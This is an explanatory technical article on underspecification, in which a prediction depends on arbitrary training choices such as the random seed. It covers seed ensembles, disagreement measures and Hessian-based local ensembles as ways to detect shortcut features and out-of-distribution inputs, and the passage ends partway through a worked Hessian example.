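# Detecting spurious correlations and out-of-distribution inputs from a prediction's sensitivity to arbitrary training choices

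## Underspecification: when the training data do not settle a prediction

The sensitivity of a prediction is how much a machine learning model's answer on one input would change if the model were retrained with different arbitrary choices. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. The result also depends on choices unrelated to the problem. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, name the random seed that fixes the starting weights, the order of the examples, and the hardware. On many inputs, these choices don't affect the answer. Where they do, the training data left the answer open, and the arbitrary choices settled it almost at random.

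Researchers use sensitivity as a warning sign of two problems. The model may have learned a shortcut, a feature that was correlated with the right answer in the training data but no longer is, or the input may be of a kind the training data didn't cover. The signal is appealing because it requires no label for the input and no list of suspected shortcuts.

Whether a choice is arbitrary depends partly on what the developer knows. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers on the subject and used this distinction to sort developers' choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones. Adding a penalty to the training loss to reduce bias is an intentional choice, while using an architecture because it is popular is a conventional one. The seed is the clearest arbitrary choice, because nobody can tell how the results of seeds 17 and 18 will differ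 until both runs have finished. Ganesh and colleagues add that most real choices are a mixture of these types.

### Three meanings of extrapolation

People often call the risky case "extrapolation", which is a vague word. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, separate three things it can mean:

- The input lies outside the support of the training data, the region where training examples can occur at all.
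- The prediction carries high statistical uncertainty, by a Bayesian or a frequentist calculation.
- The prediction depends strongly on arbitrary choices such as the seed.

Madras and colleagues call a prediction underdetermined when many answers are equally consistent with the training data, the architecture and the loss function. Sensitivity to arbitrary training choices identifies these predictions.

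Uncertainty and underdetermination overlap in meaning, since an exact Bayesian or frequentist calculation counts underdetermination as one component of uncertainty. In practice, though, an outcome can be very uncertain even when the training data settle the prediction. If a model is trained on a million tosses of a fair coin and asked for the probability of heads on the next one, every competent training run will produce a number very near one half. The outcome of the toss is as uncertain as it can be, but the prediction hardly depends on arbitrary training choices.

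### A two-feature example

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. This can happen with only two features.

Take a linear model that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and training data in which $x_1 = x_2 = y$, where the label $y$ is either 1 or −1. The only inputs in training are then (1, 1) and (−1, −1). On each of them the model's error is $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)y$, so the mean squared error is

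$$L(w_1, w_2) = (w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2.$$

This is zero for every pair of weights that sums to 1. The data fix the sum and leave the difference free.

| Weights | Training loss | Prediction on (1, 1) | Prediction on (1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (3, −2) | 0 | 1 | 5 |

All of these models are perfect on the training data and on any test set drawn from the same source. To see exactly where they part ways, write the weights as $w_1 = \tfrac12 + t$ and $w_2 = \tfrac12 - t$. The prediction on an input $(a, b)$ is then

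$$\frac{a+b}{2} + t(a-b).$$

The data determine the first term but do not constrain $t$. If $t$ varies between training runs with standard deviation $s$, the prediction varies with standard deviation $|a-b|\,s$, which is zero on (1, 1) and $2s$ on (1, −1). It is also zero on (3, 3), where every model that fits the data predicts 3. This input is well outside the support of the training data, so being outside the support is not enough to make a prediction underdetermined.

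What sets $t$ in an actual training run? Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights step by step down the slope of the loss. Here the slope is the same in both weights, so each step changes $w_1$ and $w_2$ by the same amount and their difference never moves. The prediction on (1, −1) is that difference. If the starting weights are small independent random numbers, the model's final answer on (1, −1) equals the gap between two random numbers drawn before it saw any data, and the sign of the answer is a fair coin toss. (Start both weights at zero instead and every run ends at (0.5, 0.5). The prediction is just as underdetermined as before, but rerunning the training will not reveal it.)

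Suppose $x_1$ records whether a tumour on a scan has a malignant shape, $x_2$ records whether the scan carries a mark left by one hospital's scanner, and that hospital happened to supply all the malignant cases. The mark is then a spurious correlate: it predicts the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. A scan with a malignant shape and no mark, (1, −1), is a conflict input, because the spurious correlate suggests a different label from the true one. Swapping the two columns leaves the loss unchanged, so the knowledge that shape is the feature that matters has to come from outside the training data. A doctor can therefore treat high sensitivity on (1, −1) as a warning that this patient's result depends on which feature the model picked up, but cannot use it to determine which feature is the right one.

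Conflict inputs are a special case of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data. They are an awkward case because each feature takes a familiar value and only the combination is new. Other OOD inputs are much less familiar, such as a scan of an organ that no training image showed. Such a scan belongs to a new class, so none of the model's labels is correct, whereas the unmarked tumour belongs to a known class and only looks different. A detector that works well on one of these kinds of input may work poorly on the other.

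### Stress tests on image and medical models

The linear example was built to be ambiguous. To find out whether real data leave similar ambiguity, D'Amour and 39 colleagues tested production-scale systems in work first circulated as a preprint in 2020. For each system, they devised stress tests, which measure some property that matters in use but that ordinary test accuracy does not constrain. They trained several copies of the model on the same data, usually changing only the random seed, and checked that all the copies did about equally well on the ordinary test set. They then ran the stress tests on each copy.

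For images, they trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The seed controlled the starting weights and the order of the data. The fifty copies were practically equivalent on the ordinary ImageNet test set. On ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as pixelation and motion blur to the same photographs, D'Amour and Heller report that accuracy on some tests varied between copies by "orders of magnitude more". *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) gives a more modest figure for the project as a whole, sometimes one order of magnitude, which is safer to rely on. A copy's result on one corruption was also a poor guide to its result on another, so choosing the copy that performs best on pixelated images need not yield a generally robust model.

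The effect persisted with more training data. The group repeated the experiment with BiT-L, a larger model already trained on 300 million images, and varied the seed only during fine-tuning, the final stage of training. The pattern was similar, even though the copies shared nearly everything they had learned.

The medical tests used two research pipelines that the group had validated only on randomly held-out data. One detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. When the researchers tried its models on images from a type of camera absent from training, performance varied more with the seed than the ordinary test results suggested. The other pipeline recognises skin conditions from photographs. Its overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but its accuracy for patients with a given skin type varied. This second result is somewhat less certain, because trained laypeople estimated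 the skin types from old photographs and may have got some wrong.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between training and deployment. In a structural mismatch, the training data favor the wrong rule, so any model that fits them well has learned that rule, and changing the seed will not help. Under underspecification, the pipeline could have produced a good model but had no way to prefer it. The two failures need different remedies, and only underspecification gives a reason to expect different runs to disagree.

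A finite test set makes equally good models look unequal, so some of the spread may be measurement noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) corrects for this and finds that the true error rate of standard ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models (CIFAR-10 is a smaller image benchmark) has a standard deviation of only about 0.03% between runs. If anything, this strengthens the case, because it shows that the seed barely affects how good the model is on familiar data. When the test distribution differs from the training distribution, however, real differences between runs appear, for reasons the paper leaves open.

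In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. All six runs started from identical weights, so the random seed could affect only the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On held-out audiobook speech, their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, the rates differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the best audiobook score did worst.

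Difficulty accounts for part of the gap, and the change of distribution for most of it. Harder speech produces more errors and so more room for variation, so Ginjala and colleagues divided each standard deviation by the average error rate. The result was 1.1% on easy audiobook speech, 4.7% on hard audiobook speech and 18.6% on Common Voice. A model four times as large, with three seeds, showed a milder version of the same pattern, with standard deviations of 0.06 points against 2.66.

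All of these experiments compare accuracies over whole test sets, but a warning signal is needed for individual inputs. The accuracy gap between two runs gives a lower bound on how many inputs they disagree on. If one run gets 20% of the pixelated photographs right and another gets 25%, they must differ on at least 5% of the photographs. They may differ on many more, because runs with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. In repeated CIFAR-10 training, as *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* also found, a network's error on one example has almost no bearing on its chances of making others. So a spread in stress-test accuracy proves that sensitive inputs exist, but they can also exist without a spread.

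### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians knew about the problem long before deep learning. Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses agree on the facts but tell incompatible stories. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear regression, and many of the resulting models typically fit within 1% of the best one but differ on which variables matter. In a small version of the seed experiment, Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new starting weights each time. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

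Three terms in this literature are easily confused. Underspecification is the condition in which the data and the training procedure allow several good models. A Rashomon set is the collection of those models. Ganesh and colleagues place two models in the same Rashomon set if they differ by no more than a fixed tolerance on every performance measure the developer cares about. Multiplicity is any difference in behaviour between such models that exceeds a second tolerance, and it is called predictive multiplicity when the behaviour is the prediction on individual inputs. In the two-feature example, the line $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ is the Rashomon set at zero tolerance, and the disagreement on (1, −1) is predictive multiplicity. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) relates the ideas in much the same way and presents studies of underspecification as the modern return of Breiman's effect.

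Multiplicity can be large even for simple models on ordinary data. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) describes a linear classifier for predicting reoffending that has an error rate within 1% of the baseline's but gives 17% of individuals the opposite prediction. Across all competing classifiers within that margin, 44% of individuals receive the opposite prediction from at least one.

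Ganesh and colleagues also distinguish multiplicity from uncertainty. Both can use the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the possible answers, but they average over different models. Uncertainty averages over all models, weighted by their plausibility given the data. Multiplicity averages only over models good enough to enter the Rashomon set, so a bad model whose prediction differs from the rest adds to uncertainty but not to multiplicity. Retraining from different seeds, as with a deep ensemble, only approximates multiplicity. Some runs may be too poor to belong to the set, and the set also contains models that training rarely produces, such as the weights (3, −2) in the table, which small random starting weights would almost never lead to.

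Averaging the models does not resolve the ambiguity. D'Amour compares it to averaging contradictory causal theories that fit the evidence equally well, which rarely yields the right one. When results on a stress test varied a lot between copies, the averaged model could do worse than the best single copy. In the two-feature example, averaging "shape only" and "scanner mark only" gives 0 on the conflict input, which is no answer. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) stress in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that even when all the models agree, they may all be wrong.

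### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Researchers evaluate a detector by running it on inputs whose status they know and measuring how well the scores separate positive cases (such as conflict inputs or OOD inputs) from ordinary ones. They most commonly use two numbers to summarize this separation.

AUROC, which Madras and colleagues report under the name AUC, is the probability that a random positive case, here an OOD input, scores higher than a random ordinary one. Suppose four OOD inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five ordinary inputs score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The OOD inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all five ordinary inputs, the one at 0.6 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than three. That is 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scores would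 give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector reaches 1. A value well below 0.5 means that ordinary inputs tend to score higher than OOD inputs.

FPR@95 is the share of ordinary inputs that are wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the positive cases. With four positives, catching 95% means catching all four, so the threshold drops to 0.3. Two of the five ordinary inputs score above that, so FPR@95 is 40%.

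FPR@95 depends heavily on the hardest cases. If the lowest OOD score drops from 0.3 to 0.01, AUROC falls only to 0.70, but FPR@95 rises to 100%. FPR@95 also depends on which group counts as positive. Some papers treat the ordinary inputs as the positives, which leaves AUROC unchanged but would change the original 40% to 50%. FPR@95 figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same convention. Neither metric reflects how rare the positives are in use. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector with an FPR@95 of 40% raises about 400 false alarms for every real one.

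## Retraining with different seeds and measuring disagreement

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to train the model several times, changing only the arbitrary choices, and compare the answers on each input. The developer fixes the architecture, training data, learning rate and length of training, and gives each run a different random seed. At test time, every trained copy receives the same input, and a formula turns their answers into one number that measures their disagreement. The drawback is that five copies take five times as much computing as one, both to train and to make each prediction.

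### What to vary

A seed usually controls the initial weights, the order of the data and any dropout. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated these sources of randomness in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 networks on three tabular and two image datasets, varying only one source in each pool. Changing the initial weights often produced more disagreement than changing the data order or dropout. Among the earlier studies reviewed in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, some found that initial weights matter more than data order, and at least one found the reverse.

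One possible reason is that training amplifies tiny differences, whatever their origin. Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single bit of the starting weights produces as much disagreement between runs as changing everything. The variance study reproduced this, although the result depended on how long training lasted. Hardware can therefore cause variation too, because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding. Two runs with the same seed can then produce different networks.

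For some models, training gives the same result whatever the seed. A linear model with a penalty on large weights has a single best set of weights, and training finds it from any starting point. In the two-feature example, training with a small penalty would give the weights (0.5, 0.5) every time, hiding the ambiguity just as starting from zero does.

For such models, developers can resample the data instead. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws as many examples as the dataset contains, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. On average, a sample contains about 63% of the distinct examples. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) found that the bootstrap made the neural networks it tested perform worse, and that random starting weights and shuffling supplied enough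 variety.

Resampling can also exaggerate sensitivity. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) compared pools of 253 decision trees. On one measure of disagreement, trees trained on resamples of a fixed set of 7,000 points differed more than trees that were each trained on 7,000 new points. This is probably because the resamples contained only 2,800 or 4,200 draws, so each tree was trained on fewer than half of the 7,000 points in the fixed set.

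### Three measures of disagreement

Suppose $M$ runs each produce an answer on the same input $x$. Vote disagreement uses only the label that each run ranks first. Black and colleagues defined it in 2022, in a formula that Banerjee and colleagues reproduce, as the share of pairs of runs that predict different labels:

$$d(x) = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}[h_i(x) \neq h_j(x)],$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the label from run $i$. If 45 of 50 runs predict "malignant" and five predict "benign", then 225 of the 1,225 pairs are mixed, and the disagreement is 0.18.

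The other two measures use the predicted probabilities. With two classes, let $p_i$ be the probability that run $i$ gives to the first class and $\bar p$ the average over runs. The variance of the predictions is

$$v(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (p_i - \bar p)^2.$$

Mutual information compares entropies. The entropy $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is zero for a certain prediction and reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats at $p = 0.5$ (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The mutual information is

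$$I(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i).$$

The first term measures the uncertainty of the runs' averaged prediction, and the second measures the average uncertainty of their individual predictions. The difference between the two terms comes from disagreement between the runs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use an equivalent measure, which sums how far each run's prediction lies from the average and equals $M$ times the mutual information.

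The averaged prediction alone can't distinguish an input on which every run is uncertain from one on which confident runs disagree. For example, two inputs can both have an average probability of 0.5. On the first, which might be a scan too blurred for anyone to read, every run outputs 0.5. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats and so does each run, so the mutual information is 0. On the second, half of the runs output 0.99 and half output 0.01. This might be the conflict input, with half of the runs relying on the tumour's shape and half on the scanner mark. The averaged prediction again has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but each run has an entropy of only 0.056, so the mutual information is about 0.64 nats.

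Two more inputs show where votes and probabilities part ways. (The table assumes many runs, and that runs which output exactly 0.5 break the tie in the same way.)

| Probabilities from the runs | Average | Vote disagreement | Variance | Mutual information (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Half 0.51, half 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
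| Half 0.99, half 0.55 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.17 |

Vote disagreement is as high for the third input as for the second, although the runs give almost identical probabilities for the third. For the fourth input, vote disagreement doesn't reflect the large difference between the two groups of runs, because both groups fall on the same side of 0.5. Votes are still the natural measure when only the final decision matters, or when the model outputs only a label.

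### How many runs

A small number of runs will often miss disagreement when only a minority of training runs would label an input differently. Suppose one run in ten would give the input a different label. Five runs then have a 59% chance of all agreeing, ten runs a 35% chance, and fifty runs about a 0.5% chance. If the possible runs split evenly between two labels, five are usually enough, since they would all agree only one time in 16.

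In practice, the number of networks trained depends mostly on the budget. *CHASE* (2026) describes a sequence classifier that uses three networks. A small second model uses the spread of their probabilities and the share of dissenting votes to decide whether to abstain. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks. In their ImageNet experiment, averaging five networks reduced the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%, and averaging ten reduced it only to 18.7%. These results measure accuracy, so they don't show that five runs rank inputs by sensitivity nearly as well as ten.

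The number of runs also affects how to read published figures. Many papers report ambiguity, the share of inputs on which at least two runs differ. Adding runs can raise ambiguity but never lower it, because an input counts even if only one run in a hundred differs from the rest. The average of $d(x)$ over the test set does not systematically increase with the number of runs.

### From query by committee to deep ensembles

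Before disagreement was used as a warning sign, *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed using it to choose which example a teacher should label next. Each member of the committee, called a "student", is a set of weights picked at random from all those that fit the labels so far. The algorithm looks for an input that half of the committee classifies as positive and half as negative, and requests its label. With a large committee, the label rules out half of the remaining possible weights, which amounts to one bit of information.

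Their simplest example is a guessing game in which the learner finds a hidden number between 0 and 1 by asking whether it is higher or lower than other numbers. Most random questions soon become useless because they fall outside the interval still in doubt, so the error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of questions. The error shrinks exponentially when a committee chooses the questions. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, proved that a committee of two is enough for exponential improvement, as long as the information gained per question stays above some positive minimum. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) extends the method to models that output probabilities and to data with noisy labels.

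Query by committee identifies underdetermined predictions to settle them by requesting labels. Its theory assumes that the committee is drawn uniformly from all the weights that fit the data. Retraining with new seeds reaches only some of these weights, so agreement between seeds is weaker evidence that the data determine a prediction than agreement within such a committee would be.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues similarly used deep ensembles, in which each neural network trains on the full dataset with its own random starting weights and shuffling, and the networks' predicted probabilities are averaged. They also tried training on slightly altered inputs, which helped in some cases. The ensembles gave less confident predictions on inputs from new classes. Networks trained on digits and then shown pictures of letters agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

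### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Does a given amount of disagreement mean anything by itself? Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that it often equals the error rate. Two networks trained on the same data from different seeds disagree on about as many test inputs as either of them gets wrong. They call this the generalisation disagreement equality:

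$$\mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement between two runs}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{test error of one run}].$$

Nothing about error rates alone forces this to hold. Two runs with an error rate of 10% could make identical mistakes and never disagree, or make entirely separate ones and disagree on 20% of inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal had earlier observed the equality for networks trained on separate datasets, where substantial disagreement is less surprising. Jiang and colleagues measured both cases with CIFAR-10 networks trained on 10,000 images:

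| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Data order | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

Replacing the whole training set adds only about five points to the disagreement that new initial weights or a new data order produces alone.

Disagreement between runs equals test error, on average, if the runs are calibrated as a group. With two classes, A and B, this means that 90% of the inputs for which 90% of runs vote A really are A, and the same holds for every other percentage. Two random runs disagree on such an input with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. A random run gets the A inputs wrong 10% of the time and the B inputs wrong 90% of the time, so its error rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, also 18%. The same calculation gives $2q(1-q)$ for both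 disagreement and error at any vote share $q$, so the two are equal over the whole test set.

It does not hold for each input separately. In the group above, disagreement is 18% on every input, but the chance of an error is 10% on the A inputs and 90% on the B inputs. The calibration condition is also hard to meet in the case that matters most for a warning signal, because it requires the runs to be always right when they all agree. Any mistake that every run shares therefore violates it.

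Calibration is less reliable when the distribution shifts. Jiang and colleagues tested networks on PACS, a dataset that shows the same seven kinds of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Networks pretrained on ImageNet roughly satisfied the equality for most combinations of training and test style, but not when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10, and on both datasets it deteriorated as disagreement rose. They also point out, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, that checking calibration on new data requires labels, which could be used to measure the error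 directly.

The equality cannot hold for inputs from a new class. Every answer is wrong, so the error rate is 100%, but independent runs choosing among ten labels disagree at most 90% of the time on average, even if they choose at random.

A detector only needs errors to become more common as disagreement rises. In Kirsch and Gal's experiment, the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement on both familiar and shifted images. Disagreement can therefore be useful for ranking inputs of known classes by how likely they are to be misclassified, even where it gives the wrong error rate.

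### Fifty runs per medical dataset

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) applied the direct method to medical diagnosis, training 1,500 image classifiers in groups of 50. Twenty groups covered every pairing of five datasets (abdominal CT, blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays) with four architectures, and ten more tested the effect of network size. All networks in a group started from the same ImageNet-trained weights, except in the last layer, where each network got new random values. Everything else stayed fixed, including the GPU model.

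The 50 networks were probably not always equally accurate. On breast ultrasound, accuracies within one group differed by up to 16 points, though with only 156 test images much of that could be chance. Lockfisch and colleagues treated a network as equally good if the confidence interval for its error rate overlapped that of the best one, and all but two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiment qualified. They note that this criterion is lenient. A stricter test, which compares two networks image by image, found more differences. For one architecture on abdominal CT, only 12% of the alternatives were indistinguishable from the best network by this test. The best of 50 networks is best partly by luck, which exaggerates the difference. When the comparison was with the first network trained, the figure was 67%.

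Lockfisch and colleagues call a prediction unstable if the 50 networks do not all agree on it. The share of unstable predictions ranged from 1.2%, for blood cells with the ConvNeXt architecture, to 50%, for breast ultrasound with EfficientNet-B2. Two randomly chosen networks from the ultrasound group still agreed on 89.4% of the images, so most of the instability came from small minorities of networks. In the blood-cell group, two networks agreed on 99.6%. There was also more training data for blood cells (about 12,000 images) than for breast ultrasound (546).

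Next, they combined the networks into ensembles of two, five and ten that answer only when all members agree. This made the answers more reproducible in most groups. With ResNet-50 on abdominal CT, two single networks agreed on 95.9% of images. When an ensemble of ten gave an answer, a second ensemble of ten gave the same answer 97.5% of the time. The 97.5% figure counts abstentions by the second ensemble as disagreements, so it understates the gain. This may also be why two of the breast ultrasound groups appeared to get worse, with one falling from 90.0% to 87.9%. The answers the ensembles gave were also more often correct.

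Coverage, the share of images that receive an answer, fell as the ensembles grew. An ensemble of two abstains only when its members disagree, which happened on average for 0.4% of the blood cells in the most stable group and 10.6% of the ultrasounds in the least stable one. An ensemble of ten abstains more often, but never on an image where all 50 networks agree, so its abstention rate must be between 0.4% and 1.2% in the first group and between 10.6% and 50% in the second. For breast ultrasound, an ensemble of ten could therefore send a large share of patients' images back to a doctor.

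Abstention did not help with images that all the networks got wrong, which were most prominent in the X-ray data. Every X-ray network had an error rate of at least 16%, but two networks from the same group disagreed on only about 3% to 4% of predictions. Each X-ray label is a yes-or-no answer, so two networks disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. Two networks from the same group therefore shared roughly nine in ten of their errors. The generalisation disagreement equality, which Lockfisch and colleagues cite to explain how error and disagreement relate, does not hold here, because the error rate was at least four times the disagreement rate.

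This may be partly because the X-ray networks were trained so similarly. They shared all their pretrained weights and saw the data in the same order, and they trained for a single pass, so small differences in the last layer had little time to grow. Varying more of the training might have exposed some of the shared errors.

Larger networks made predictions more stable only where they were also more accurate. On retinal scans, moving from EfficientNet-B0 to the larger B4 raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1% and the share of stable predictions by 9.9 percentage points. On X-rays, neither figure changed much, but 5.2% of predictions switched between stable and unstable. The larger networks disagreed on some images that all the smaller ones had misclassified, which made those errors detectable, but other images went from reliably correct to unstable.

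### Is the variation harmless?

Most of this disagreement may be only noise on ambiguous inputs. The best evidence for this comes from *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, which trained the same CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times. Test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, more than four times the standard deviation of the true error rate. Runs in the top quarter on one half of the test images did only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Errors on different images were also largely unrelated. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. Both were correct in 21.83% of runs, close to the 21.97% expected if the two were independent.

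Calibration explains why such variation is unavoidable. If 35% of runs label each image in some group as a cat, and 35% of the images in that group are cats, then the runs' labels for each image amount to tosses of a coin that lands on "cat" 35% of the time. With two classes and $n$ test images, the resulting variance in test accuracy is approximately the error rate divided by $2n$. For an error rate of 5% and 10,000 images, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. The formula closely matched the observed variation across 511 two-class tasks built from CIFAR-10. On this view, changing the seed redistributes errors among hard images without changing the model's quality.

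Lockfisch and colleagues argue that even when models have equal average quality, the diagnosis for a patient with a hard image may depend on the random seed, and a doctor would want to know this whether the cause is a shortcut or a blurred scan. The objection is stronger against using disagreement to find shortcuts or OOD inputs, because any ambiguous but ordinary image can cause a false alarm. Kirsch and Gal make the related point that vote disagreement measures total uncertainty, which includes ambiguity in the labels as well as uncertainty about which model is right.

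Mutual information is meant to exclude ambiguous inputs, since it is zero when every run outputs 0.5. This works only if each run's probabilities reflect the ambiguity, and single networks are usually overconfident, as Jiang and colleagues note. If some runs output 0.99 and others 0.01 on an ambiguous image, its mutual information will also be high.

The evidence that variation between runs is harmless also comes mainly from familiar data. The true standard deviation between runs was larger in two exceptions, fine-tuning and distribution shift. It was about 2 percentage points when BERT-Large, a language model, was fine-tuned. Across 1,000 ImageNet networks, it rose from about 0.03 points on ordinary test images to 0.257 points on sketches of the same classes. If errors on different images were independent, they would average out over a large test set, so a spread that remains means that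 these errors tend to occur in the same runs.

A quarter of a point is still small, and much of the disagreement on sketches may be ordinary noise. But differences in learned features would produce correlated errors. In the two-feature example, a run that relies on the scanner mark gets every conflict input wrong, while a run that relies on shape gets every one right. A developer with a batch of flagged inputs can therefore check whether the runs split into the same groups on all of them. If they do, the runs have probably learned different rules. If the images were just ambiguous, the groups would tend to change from one image to the next.

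## Local ensembles: estimating sensitivity from one trained network

Retraining measures sensitivity directly, but every extra run costs as much as the first. Madras and colleagues, who presented their method at the ICLR conference in 2020, estimate sensitivity from a single network that has already finished training. Instead of retrained copies, they use small changes to the network's weights that hardly affect its training loss. All the networks that such changes can produce fit the training data about equally well, and together they make up the local ensemble. If the prediction on a new input varies across the local ensemble, the training data did not settle it. Nobody has to build or run these networks, because the curvature of the loss is enough to calculate how much their predictions vary. (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles*, describe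 the same method and results, with "underspecification" in place of "extrapolation".)

### Steep and flat directions

Write the network's $p$ weights as one vector $\theta$, and let $\theta^*$ be their values after training. If training has run to completion, the slope of the loss at $\theta^*$ is close to zero, so the effect of a small change $\Delta$ depends on the curvature:

$$L(\theta^* + \Delta) - L(\theta^*) \approx \tfrac12\, \Delta^\top H \Delta.$$

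Here $H$ is the Hessian, the $p \times p$ matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvectors $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_p$ are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the curvature of the loss along $\xi_j$. A step of length $\delta$ along $\xi_j$ changes the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda_j\delta^2$. For example, a step of 0.1 adds 0.02 to the loss if the eigenvalue is 4, but only 0.0000005 if it is 0.0001.

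The training data tightly constrain the weights along steep directions, which have large eigenvalues, and barely constrain them along flat directions, whose eigenvalues are close to zero. Training often stops at a saddle point, where some eigenvalues are negative, so Madras and colleagues sort the eigenvalues by absolute value. They treat the top $m$ directions as steep and the other $p - m$ as flat.

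Neural networks have far more flat directions than steep ones. Earlier studies of classifiers found that the number of clearly steep directions is roughly the number of classes minus one, according to *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021).

### The score

The calculation has four steps:

1. After training, find the $m$ steepest eigenvectors of the Hessian.
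2. For a test input $x$, compute the gradient $g(x)$ of the prediction with respect to the weights. Each entry is the rate at which the prediction changes as one weight changes.
3. Subtract the components of $g(x)$ that lie along the steep eigenvectors.
4. Take the length of what remains.

In symbols, the score is

$$\mathcal{E}_m(x) = \lVert U^\top g(x) \rVert = \Big\lVert g(x) - \sum_{j \le m} (\xi_j^\top g(x))\, \xi_j \Big\rVert,$$

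where the columns of $U$ are the flat eigenvectors. The right-hand form is the useful one in practice, because it involves only the $m$ steep eigenvectors and not the much larger number of flat ones. (Madras and colleagues also write the score as the sum of $(\xi_j^\top g)^2$ over the flat directions, which is actually its square. The slip doesn't affect the ranking of inputs or the AUROC.)

The score is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction across the local ensemble, provided that the prediction changes linearly with the weights. To see why, draw a random weight change $z$ with mean zero and covariance $\epsilon I$, so that it is equally likely to point in any direction on average, and keep only its flat part, $\Delta = UU^\top z$. The linearised change in the prediction is

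$$g^\top \Delta = (U^\top g)^\top (U^\top z).$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so $U^\top z$ also has covariance $\epsilon I$. The change therefore has variance $\epsilon \lVert U^\top g \rVert^2 = \epsilon\, \mathcal{E}_m(x)^2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\mathcal{E}_m(x)$. The user chooses $\epsilon$, which sets the size of the changes, so the score can rank inputs for one network but has no natural unit.

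In the two-feature example, where the loss is $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$, all four second derivatives equal 2:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

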